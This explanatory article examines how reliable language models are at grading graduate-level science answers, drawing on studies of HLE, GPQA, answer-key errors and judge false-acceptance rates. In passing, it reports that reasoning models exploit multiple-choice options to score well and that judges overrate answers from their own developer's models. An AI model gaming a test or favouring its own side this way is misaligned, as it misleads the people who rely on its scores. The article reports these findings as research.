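# How reliable are language models as judges of hard science answers when answer keys are scarce?

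## What does it mean for a language model to judge a science answer?

A language model acts as a judge when someone gives it a question and an answer, usually written by another model, and asks whether the answer is correct. Developers use these judgments to score models on tests and to decide which outputs to reward in training, mostly because having a qualified person read every answer is slow and expensive. In graduate-level science, judges would be most useful on questions that have no trusted answer, but without one it is hard to check how accurate the judge is.

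### One question, two kinds of judging

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 expert-written questions, known as HLE. One of its chemistry questions, used here as an example, concerns a molecule with seven double bonds that turns into the methyl ester of endiandric acid B when heated to 100 °C. The molecule undergoes two ring closures, which chemists call electrocyclizations, and then a cycloaddition, in which two parts of the molecule join. The question asks for the type of each step. The type of a ring closure depends on the number of π electrons involved and whether the ends of the chain rotate the same way (conrotatory) or opposite ways (disrotatory). The type of the cycloaddition depends on the number of atoms that each part contributes. The standard organic chemistry answer is [8π]-con, [6π]-dis and [4+2].

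Suppose a model replies that an eight-electron conrotatory closure comes first, then a six-electron disrotatory one, then a Diels–Alder reaction. This reply is the candidate answer. If the judge also has the answer key, a trusted answer usually written by an expert, it only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. The judge needs a little chemistry to recognise a Diels–Alder reaction as a [4+2] cycloaddition, but it doesn't need to be able to work out the cascade. This task is usually called answer matching.

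HLE's own scores come from answer matching. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of the HLE paper, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors describe using o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare each answer with the key while allowing for equivalent formats, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists an "Equality Checker LLM" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as the grader for HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the test.

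Without a key, a judge has to rely on the chemistry itself. If the candidate answer is [8π]-dis, [6π]-con and [4+2], the format, electron counts and cycloaddition are right, but both rotations are wrong. To reject it, the judge has to know that a heat-driven ring closure is conrotatory with 4n electrons and disrotatory with 4n + 2, and has to see that the counts fit this molecule. People use "judge" and "verifier" whether or not the model has a key, so readers can easily mistake high accuracy in one situation for evidence about the other.

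Both tasks end in a single verdict, accept or reject. Judges also make pairwise choices, picking the better of two answers. Artificial Analysis uses both forms in a test of office work (not science). It grades single submissions pass or fail and compares pairs of submissions, with ties allowed. It then converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Pairwise comparison suits qualities like presentation, which have no natural pass mark, but it suits correctness less well because the better answer can still be wrong. If one answer in ten is correct and answers are paired at random, both are wrong in 81% of pairs, and the judge will still name a winner in most of those.

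### What it takes to write a key: GPQA and HLE

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those fields. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a registry of AI benchmarks, people with PhDs in the relevant field answer 65% of them correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes found later. Skilled people from outside the field answer only 34% correctly, even with more than half an hour of unrestricted web access.

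Testers usually use GPQA's Diamond subset, its 198 hardest and best-vetted questions. The *GPQA* page in a UK government library of evaluations lists a human expert baseline of 69.7% for this subset. Models passed that some time ago. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and GPT-6 Astra now ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page with 96.3%. That leaves about seven wrong answers, far too few to measure how often a judge would accept the model's mistakes. Anyone testing a judge on GPQA has to take candidate answers from weaker models.

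HLE was designed to stay difficult for models for longer. A question went to review only if several leading models failed it. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field then gave each question one to three reviews, which left some 6,000 candidates. From these, the organisers and expert reviewers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set held in reserve. Every question came with a short, checkable answer and a written solution. After the release, the organisers took corrections from the public, and Scale AI describes an audit that removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search and replaced some of them from a backup pool. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, while physics, chemistry, and biology and medicine together make up 27%, so an HLE score only partly measures performance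 in science.

The HLE consortium's first results were 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. These scores were low partly by design, because the organisers had removed questions that the models of the day could answer. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. Scores rose quickly during 2026, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, gives Claude Fable 5 a then-record 53%, although the model refused 9% of the questions.

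The HLE consortium asked each model to state its confidence, and the models of 2024 and 2025 often gave wrong answers with high confidence. So a confident tone in a candidate answer was poor evidence that the answer was right.

### Why labels run short

A label is a trusted verdict that a candidate answer is correct or incorrect. An answer key makes labels easy to produce, because once an expert has written it, anyone can match any number of answers against it. Without a key, someone competent has to read each answer, which may not happen for several reasons.

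The most obvious reason is that few people are competent to do the work, and they work slowly. HLE needed nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions, a prize pool of $500,000 and the offer of co-authorship. The GPQA figures suggest that hiring clever generalists would not solve this. Even after long web searches, the outsiders scored 34%, less than ten points above the 25% expected from blind guessing among four options.

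Some answer keys cover only the final answer. One GPQA physics question asks which of four energy differences would let an observer clearly resolve two energy levels, with options from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. A wider gap is always easier to resolve, so if only one option is right, it must be the largest. A model could pick it, and match the key, without understanding why energy levels have a width. HLE's organisers encouraged contributors who saw a right answer with faulty reasoning to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices. This makes lucky answers rarer, but it doesn't label the reasoning as right or wrong, and a reader needs that label when the candidate answer is a derivation.

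Experts can also disagree with the key. Even after discounting identified mistakes, specialists' answers differed from the key on about a quarter of GPQA questions in their own field. Either the specialist or the question may be at fault, since published keys do contain errors. Question writers sometimes settle a dispute by specifying whose research to follow, which a scientist working on an unresolved question can't do. For example, a sample HLE linguistics question on the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew names four scholars and asks for an answer based on their research.

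Sometimes there is no answer key because nobody knows the answer. HLE admits only questions with a known solution, but research mostly deals with questions that don't have one yet. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of two new models, reports that they solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing before release. No key for those problems could have existed beforehand, so a judge would have had only the question and the candidate answer. More expert time can relieve the other shortages, but here it helps only as far as experts can check an answer they could not have produced.

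### Four outcomes and the base rate

A judge can accept a correct answer, accept a wrong one, reject a correct one or reject a wrong one. Two rates describe its behaviour. The true acceptance rate, a (also called the true positive rate, recall or sensitivity), is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The false acceptance rate, f (also called the false positive rate), is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect judge has a = 100% and f = 0%, while one that decides by coin toss has 50% for both.

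How far a verdict can be trusted also depends on the answers being judged. The base rate, θ, is the share of candidate answers that are correct, which is the true score of the model that wrote them. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it is the figure that matters when deciding whether to believe an acceptance.

Suppose 1,000 candidate answers have θ = 10%, roughly how the better models of early 2025 did on HLE, and an invented judge accepts a = 80% of correct answers and f = 30% of wrong ones. The judge accepts 80 of the 100 correct answers and 270 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 80 of the 350 accepted answers are correct, a precision of 23%. Using the share of accepted answers as the model's score gives 35% instead of the true 10%, an error that a small set of expert labels can correct. A developer who rewards every accepted answer in training will give more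 than three quarters of the rewards to wrong answers.

Yet this judge is right about 710 of 1,000 answers, since it correctly accepts 80 and correctly rejects 630. Its 71% accuracy is lower than the 90% a program would achieve by rejecting every answer unread.

Now give the same judge, with a and f unchanged, 1,000 answers from a much stronger model, one that gets 74% right.

| | θ = 10% | θ = 74% |
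|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80 | 592 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 270 | 78 |
| Correct answers rejected | 20 | 148 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 630 | 182 |
| Score according to the judge | 35% | 67% |
| Precision | 23% | 88% |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 97% | 55% |
| Judge's accuracy | 71% | 77% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Precision has risen to 88%, although the judge is no better than before. Its rejections are now less reliable. Only about 55% of the rejected answers are wrong, so discarding them all would remove 148 correct answers along with 182 wrong ones.

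In the table, the judge accepts a share aθ + f(1 − θ) of all answers, and precision is aθ divided by that share. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/f, which is about 2.7 here. If the odds start at 1 to 9, an accepted answer is still more likely to be wrong than correct, but if they start at nearly 3 to 1, acceptance raises them to more than 7 to 1.

The first formula also shows that a lenient judge shrinks the measured differences between models. A model with no correct answers would still score 30%, and each real gain of ten points would appear as a gain of five. The 64-point climb from 10% to 74% would appear as a climb of 32 points.

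Raw accuracy overstates a judge's skill when one outcome dominates, so many studies give a chance-corrected figure instead. Cohen's κ is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. In the first case, the judge accepts 35% of answers, and 10% are correct according to the true labels. Two graders who accepted answers independently at random at those rates would both accept 3.5% of the time and both reject 58.5% of the time, so they would agree on 62% of answers. The judge's 71% is 9 points above that, out of a possible 38, which gives κ = 0.24. The program that rejects everything gets zero. Scott's π, a similar statistic, calculates chance agreement from the average of the two acceptance rates and is 0.17 here. Both statistics depend on the base rate, and at θ = 74% both are 0.46 for the same judge. A κ measured on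 one model's answers therefore doesn't show how well the judge performs on another's, and a study that gives a and f separately is more useful than one that gives only a summary figure.

Which error rate is more worth reducing also depends on the base rate. At θ = 10%, a judge that accepted every correct answer but also 30% of wrong ones would have a precision of only 27%. Keeping a at 80% and cutting f to about 9% would raise precision to 50%, and a precision of 90% would require f near 1%. At θ = 74%, a developer who wants to trust the judge's rejections gains more from raising a than from lowering f. With f still at 30%, raising a from 80% to 95% increases the share of rejected answers that are wrong from 55% to 83%.

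## How reliable is a judge that has the answer key?

When the key is correct and the question has a single right answer, recent language models can tell whether an answer matches the key about as well as people can. Most of the remaining risk is that the key is wrong. In the chemistry and biology part of HLE, experts have disputed somewhere between a sixth and a third of the keys.

### Why matching is usually easier

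*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses sets to describe the difference between judging with and without an answer key. A question has a set of correct answers, often a large one, because every paraphrase of a correct answer is also correct. A judge without the key must decide whether the candidate answer belongs to that set, while a judge with the key (a matcher) only has to compare it with one known member.

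One of their examples comes from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The task is to find the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The key is 0 J/K, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, calculated only the gas's gain and answered 2.89 J/K. Its formula and arithmetic are fine, so a judge without a key has to notice the word "total" and know what it implies, while a matcher, which has the key, only has to see that 2.89 is not 0.

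Checking an answer directly can also be easier than comparing it with a key. Suppose the task is to produce a graph, a network of points joined by lines, that contains a cycle. Checking a graph for a cycle is quick. Matching it to a reference graph means finding out whether the two have the same structure under different labels, which is the graph isomorphism problem and much harder in general. (The paper calls this problem NP-hard, which no one had proved at the time.) A more practical difficulty is that many different graphs contain a cycle, so a correct answer may not match the key. The same would happen with a request for a molecule that meets some specification, or for a workable synthesis route.

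### How closely matchers agree with people

Chandak and colleagues first compared grading methods on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can label each answer right or wrong. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model that got about half of the hardest problems right.

The researchers also tested three multiple-choice methods that don't use a judge. The model answers the question again in one of these formats, and they use that result in place of a verdict on its free-form answer. In the standard format, the model sees all the options and picks one. In the verification format, it sees them one at a time and has to accept only the right one. In the cloze format, the researchers take whichever option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

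| Method | Agreement with the labels on MATH (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Matching, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging without a key, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, verification | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, standard | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, cloze | 0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3 reached a π of 0.72 without the answer key and 0.98 with it, so the key accounts for the difference. With about half the answers correct, 0.72 means roughly 14 wrong verdicts in 100, and 0.98 means about one. A model about one four-hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3 did nearly as well when it had the key.

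The verification format put Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% found by matching, because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. The format's agreement score (π) was only 0.43. A method can therefore get a model's overall score almost right while misjudging many individual answers, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer is correct needs the agreement score.

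For science, the researchers used GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro without the answer options, so models had to write their own answers. Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B) answered all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, for a total of 792 responses. For MMLU-Pro, the researchers drew 800 questions balanced across subjects and gave 200 to each model. Two of the researchers independently graded every response on a five-point scale. They used web searches and calculators, and allowed numerical answers an error of up to 1%. Each grader spent about five minutes on a GPQA-Diamond question and its four responses.

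Many questions, such as "which of the following" questions, can't be answered without their options. The analysis included only the 126 GPQA-Diamond and 493 MMLU-Pro questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer.

The methods ranked in the same order on both tests. The two people agreed closely with each other, and the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with them within the range of human disagreement. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 matcher came close to that level. Judges without a key did clearly worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged without a key, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

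These results are good evidence that models can match responses to a key, but they are a little unfair to judges without one. The two human graders couldn't be specialists in every subject of GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so they graded by comparing each response with the key. If a key was wrong, the matcher and the human made the same mistake and counted as agreeing, while a judge that recognised the correct answer counted as wrong.

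The study also did not test deliberate attempts to fool the matcher. The matcher was prompted to accept any response that contained everything in the key, even if it contained more, so it might have marked a list of several possible answers correct. On ordinary responses, the matchers DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, and none seemed to favour its own answers.

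Multiple choice did badly because the options give away information. After training on the options alone, without the questions, Qwen3-4B picked the right answer to 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, against 10% by chance. In the nitrogen question, the correct option is the only one without a unit. Removing the options from GPQA-Diamond cut scores by more than 20%, and the best model tested in 2025 got only 60%. The problem persists in newer models. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options, and found that reasoning models are especially good at exploiting the options.

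Matchers still need some tuning. Scale AI warns that different judge models and prompts can give slightly different HLE scores in borderline cases, such as how precise a number must be. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August, including HLE, more robust grading raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged. The earlier graders had presumably rejected a few correct answers.

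### How many of HLE's keys are wrong?

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers. The audit combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers*. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

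One disputed question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. Chemists predict that it would be a solid rather than a gas. FutureHouse also found papers on the Earth's noble gases, one of them from 2002, that don't include it. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would be marked wrong.

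In a revised version of their HLE paper, Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the choice of flagging rule. Phan and colleagues also argued that other expert-level tests show similar disagreement. None of these figures is quite an error rate, because experts can wrongly dispute a correct answer or approve a wrong one.

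HLE's filter let through only questions that leading models failed. This made questions with wrong keys more likely to survive, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys and all of these passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to review, or 27%. Reviewers could have removed these questions, but HLE's rules did not require them to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

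In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first checked each question, its key and its written solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts reviewed the results and approved 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams then independently repaired the questions that seemed fixable, and a last review yielded 1,143 revised versions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because they needed rarer expertise or experts couldn't agree.

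More than 668 of HLE's keys are probably right, because a question needed positive evidence to be approved and many revisions changed only the written solution. The test results allow a better estimate of how many questions were faulty. The researchers scored seven models before and after revision, both on all the text-only questions and on only those whose wording or key had changed. For five of the models, the overall gain was 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or key that experts could repair.

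Among the questions that the first stage did not approve, 38% of the biology and medicine keys were wrong. In physics, the auditors found fewer than 30% of the keys clearly valid and could not decide about most of the rest. The audit therefore doesn't show whether HLE's physics keys are better or worse than its biology keys.

The audit's results call for some caution because models took part in it. Grok 4.1's score on the changed questions rose from 8% to 43%, although it scored only 29% on the whole revised test. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 also did better on the changed questions than overall. Perhaps many of these questions were never hard, and passed the difficulty filter only because their keys were wrong. But the models that proposed repairs had also been given earlier model answers, which may have biased some new keys towards answers that models tend to produce. Experts made the final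 decisions, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

HLE's makers have continued to revise it. Scale AI says that the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an updated fork of the test, on September 17, 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The new version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the reserve set. It is meant to give researchers a test to move to once leading models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original, the score beyond which errors in the test hide further progress. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes another cleaned set, HLE-Diamond, as refined and updated, with equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions and 272 that include an image. That description doesn't include what share of the answer keys an independent expert would dispute, which a user would still want to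 know.

Faulty questions are common in other tests too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several benchmarks, from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

### What a wrong key does to a score

One HLE question describes a patient with a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and asks where the damage is. The original key gave the reticular formation. Zhai and colleagues changed this to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. A matcher that applied the old key correctly would reject "midbrain". One that knew some neurology might overrule the key, although its instructions are only to compare the two answers. Researchers test for such overruling with deliberately wrong references.

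We can easily estimate how much wrong keys lower a model's score. Let θ be the model's true score and w the share of keys that are wrong, and assume that the model does equally well on all questions and never matches a wrong key. It then loses a point whenever it answers correctly and the key is wrong, so its measured score is (1 − w)θ, which is wθ below its true score. The table uses w = 18%, which counts every disagreement in the makers' own review as an error.

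| | θ = 10% | θ = 50% | θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the key | 8.2% | 41% | 73.8% |
| Points lost | 1.8 | 9 | 16.2 |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 2% | 15% | 62% |

With 18% of the answers in the key wrong, even a perfect model would score only 82%. A weak model loses little, because it would have got most of the affected questions wrong anyway. A strong model loses nearly all 18 points, and most of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

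This matters even more for anyone who uses the key to test a judge. A perfect judge working without the key would accept every correct answer, including those the key rejects, so it would appear to have a false acceptance rate of 2% on the weakest model's answers and 62% on the strongest model's. A high false acceptance rate measured on a strong model's answers may therefore reflect errors in the key more than errors by the judge.

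Real models' scores don't fit the formula exactly. In the results from Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score and gained 7.8 points from the revision, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored much lower and gained 11.5. On the changed questions, the stronger models had matched the original keys more often (about 20% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for DeepSeek-V3.2), so the revision could add less to their scores. The ranking of the seven models stayed the same, except that the revision broke a tie.

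Some of those matches may have been undeserved. FutureHouse also disputed a question about how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The answer in the key is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant standard as requiring immediate use, with the one-hour limit applying only to vials. They traced the confusion to an online slide presentation, and noted that AI research tools often reach HLE's answer through the same slide. If the key is wrong, a model can be marked correct for repeating the mistake that misled the question's author.

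Wrong keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after revision. Some answers it had given with high confidence were correct but had been marked wrong.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Even a perfect key doesn't help a judge detect a lucky answer like the one to the GPQA question on energy levels. In the nitrogen question, a matcher would accept an answer of 0 J/K based on the false premise that entropy can't change at constant temperature, and would reject Gemma's sound calculation of the wrong quantity.

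Expert solutions can also be faulty when the final answer is correct. Among the chemistry questions that did not pass the first stage of the HLE-Verified audit, 67% had a valid key and 70% had an invalid written solution, so at least 37% had both. Some of the faults were only errors of notation, and these questions are not typical of HLE. Correcting the solutions does not change any model's score, because scoring uses only the question and the key.

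Overlooking bad reasoning behind a matching answer may not matter much for ranking models on short factual questions. It matters more in training, where a developer who rewards every matching answer will also reward some bad reasoning, and in research, where other scientists often want to use the derivation. Catching such errors takes a grader that reads the steps, usually with a rubric that lists what a sound solution must contain.

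## How accurate are judges on graduate-level questions without a key?

Judges without a key accept many wrong answers to graduate-level questions. Three 2025 models given a plain prompt accepted between 45% and 89% of wrong answers to HLE questions. The strictest procedure cut this to about 6%, but it also rejected three quarters of the correct answers. Few results are available for 2026 models. Some of these models look much better on GPQA, but on HLE a strong judge still accepted about 39% of wrong answers.

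### 500 HLE answers with the key withheld

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test. They wanted judges that could screen answers to unsolved questions. They couldn't score verdicts on those, so they used HLE as a substitute, hiding the key from the judge and then checking the verdicts against it. They excluded multiple-choice questions and questions with images, then drew 500 at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three OpenAI models (o3, o3-mini and o4-mini) answered 100 questions each. The sample covers all of HLE's subjects, so most of it is probably not science.

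The plain prompt simply asks whether the given answer is correct. Nie and colleagues compared it with three more specific checks:

- The correctness check asks whether the answer is both accurate and complete.
- The fact and logic check looks for factual errors, slips in arithmetic and faulty inferences.
- The cycle consistency check has the judge work out which question the answer seems to address, then compare that with the real question.

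Cycle consistency catches answers that don't address the question. It would probably not catch the wrong answer to the endiandric acid question, "[8π]-dis, [6π]-con and [4+2]", because that answer clearly addresses a question about the types of three ring-forming steps. The correctness check and the fact and logic check could catch it, but only if the model knows the rule for the rotations.

A judge can also repeat a check, either by starting afresh each time or by reconsidering its last verdict. It then accepts the answer if most verdicts are positive, or only if all of them are. The strictest designs run the three checks in sequence, starting with cycle consistency and ending with correctness. In the standard version of this pipeline, the judge runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is negative. The version that did best ran the pipeline with both o3 and Gemini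 2.5 Pro and required both to accept the answer, which can take 18 verdicts.

We can calculate the false acceptance rate f from the published accuracy, precision and recall (the true acceptance rate, a). With the plain prompt, Claude's recall was 90.77% (59 of 65 correct answers) and its precision was 13.26% (59 of 445 accepted answers). It therefore accepted 386 of the 435 wrong answers, or 89%. Most of the published results fit 65 correct answers out of 500, and a few fit 65 out of 499, perhaps because one verdict was missing. Some don't fit 65 correct answers, and the table gives no f for those.

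| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | a | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 91% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctness check | 30.2% | 14.9% | 92% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctness check five times, unanimous | 41.2% | 15.8% | 82% | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pipeline | 73.2% | 20.0% | 16% | – |
| o3-mini, plain prompt | 24.0% | 14.3% | 97% | 87% |
| o3-mini, pipeline | 34.4% | 15.8% | 94% | 74% |
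| o3, plain prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78% | 45% |
| o3, correctness check five times, majority | 73.1% | 25.9% | 57% | 24% |
| o3, correctness check five times, unanimous | 83.8% | 26.5% | 14% | 6% |
| o3, pipeline | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34% | – |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pipeline, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 25% | 6% |
| Rejecting every answer | 87.0% | – | 0% | 0% |

With the plain prompt, Claude accepted correct and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Of the answers it accepted, 13.3% were correct, compared with 13% of all answers. o3 did better with the same prompt, but it still accepted nearly four wrong answers for every correct one.

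Repeating the correctness check did not help Claude catch more wrong answers. It accepted 79% of them with a single check and 80% with a majority vote of five checks. A model that overlooks an error once will often overlook it again. A majority vote of five different models on correctness still accepted 62% of wrong answers, more than o3 accepted alone with the plain prompt, because the lenient judges could outvote the careful ones.

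### What the strictest judge can and can't do

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well these judges performed. Claude's accuracy rose from 21.6% with the plain prompt to 73.2% with the pipeline, but with the pipeline it accepted only 16% of correct answers. Rejecting all 500 answers would give an accuracy of 87%, higher than that of any judge in the study.

The best judge, the pipeline with two models, accepted 40 of the 500 answers, and 16 of those were correct. That can still save an expert some time, since 40 answers picked at random should include only about five correct ones. But the judge rejected the other 49 correct answers, so it is more useful for finding a few promising answers than for measuring how many are right.

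The precision of 40% is low partly because correct answers were rare. An acceptance by this judge multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/f, which is about 4.5, compared with about 1.7 for o3 with the plain prompt and 1.0 for Claude. If half the candidate answers had been correct, the best judge's precision would have been about 82%. This assumes that a and f stay the same, but they may not, because a model that gets half of HLE right may also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

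The 40% is uncertain. It rests on only 40 accepted answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55%. It is also the best result from 43 judge designs tried on these questions, so luck probably raised it. Errors in HLE's key would have lowered it. If 18% of the keys were wrong, as HLE's makers found for a biology, chemistry and health subset, about 14 of the 435 answers marked wrong would be correct. At its usual acceptance rate, the judge would have accepted three or four of those, which would bring its precision close to 50%. The same correction makes almost no difference to Claude with the plain prompt, which accepted 386 answers marked wrong.

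Users can't count on making such a judge precise enough by making it stricter. These judges only accept or reject an answer, so they have no probability threshold to raise. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of repetitions in o3's pipeline from three to five, precision fell from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%, because the extra checks removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. With five unanimous correctness checks, o3 accepted 25 wrong answers, close to the best judge's 24, but only nine correct ones.

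### Different judges produce different rankings

Even a lenient judge might correctly identify the best of several models. If a judge has the same a and f for every model's answers, and a is larger than f, the better model always gets the higher score. Nie and colleagues tested this by having six judges of varying strength rank the five models that wrote the answers.

The six rankings disagreed badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and o3-mini each came first according to at least one judge, and some dropped several places when the judge changed. A more accurate judge did not reliably give a better ranking, although the most accurate one, the o3 pipeline, reproduced the answer key's order. Someone without the key could not have told which ranking was right.

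Rankings can change like this only if a or f differs between models, or if the samples are too small. When the judge is lenient, even a tiny difference can change the ranking. Suppose a judge accepts 91% of correct answers from both models, but 88% of wrong answers from model A and 90% from model B. If A gets half its answers right and B gets none right, A scores 89.5% and B scores 90%. Real judges have such biases; for instance, they overrate answers from models made by their own developer.

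Answer matching didn't have this problem in the tests by Chandak and colleagues, where different matchers ranked models in nearly the same order. Scores from a judge without a key therefore need some human checking before anyone uses them to compare models.

### Open-weight judges on GPQA

HLE mixes science with many other subjects, but *JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports GPQA results separately for biology, chemistry and physics. An older GPT model wrote the answers, with explanations, and sixteen open-weight models judged each answer correct or wrong without seeing the key. The smallest judge had 0.6 billion parameters, and several had 70 billion or more.

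| | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged | 62 | 83 | 62 |
| Right answers judged | 15 | 17 | 38 |
| Wrong answers rejected, lowest to highest judge | 0–18% | 0–28% | 0–18% |
| Right answers accepted, lowest to highest judge | 87–100% | 75–100% | 81–100% |
| Wrong answers rejected by Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Wrong answers rejected by Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 28% | 18% |

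Every judge accepted at least 72% of the wrong answers in every subject, and several accepted nearly all of them. Llama 3.3 70B accepted every answer in biology and chemistry, so its verdicts there were useless. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest acceptance rate for wrong answers, in chemistry, where it accepted 60 of the 83. It also accepted nearly all the right answers there, but only about one in five of the answers it accepted was correct.

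Since these judges accepted almost everything, their overall accuracy mostly reflects how often the model that wrote the answers was right. In physics, where 38% of the answers were right, all sixteen judges scored between 37% and 43%. In biology, where about 19% were right, they scored between 19% and 31%. A judge could therefore appear better at physics than at biology just because a larger share of the physics answers were right.

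The samples are small, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge. A single answer changes the true acceptance rate in biology by nearly seven points. The false acceptance rates are based on more answers and would be poor even after allowing for any plausible sampling error. But they may be weak evidence about better models, since all the judges were open-weight models from 2025 or earlier.

Larger judges weren't consistently stricter. In biology, Gemma 3 4B rejected 18% of wrong answers, more than any other judge, while Llama 3.3 70B rejected none. Yet Llama 3.3 70B rejected 87% of wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so a developer who had tested it only on those would have expected it to be much stricter on GPQA than it was.

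### Choosing the right answer from a pair

A judge that accepts nearly everything may still be able to tell which of two answers is better. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2025) tests this with 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one wrong response to the same question. Of these pairs, 154 test knowledge, using MMLU-Pro questions from 14 disciplines, including physics and chemistry but also law. The rest test logical reasoning, mathematics and coding.

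GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair, so they resemble each other in style, and a judge can't pick the right one by recognising the stronger author. The researchers sampled several responses to each question and kept only the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. They also removed responses that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their format.

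Each judge compared every pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. It scored a point if it chose the correct response both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. If it chose a different response when the order changed, the verdict counted as wrong.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
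| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That is a little harsh, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the correct response in both orders for only 25% of pairs, and one that always preferred the first response would score zero. GPT-4o scored 51% on the knowledge pairs, so it often recognised the correct response, but it preferred the wrong one or contradicted itself on about half the pairs.

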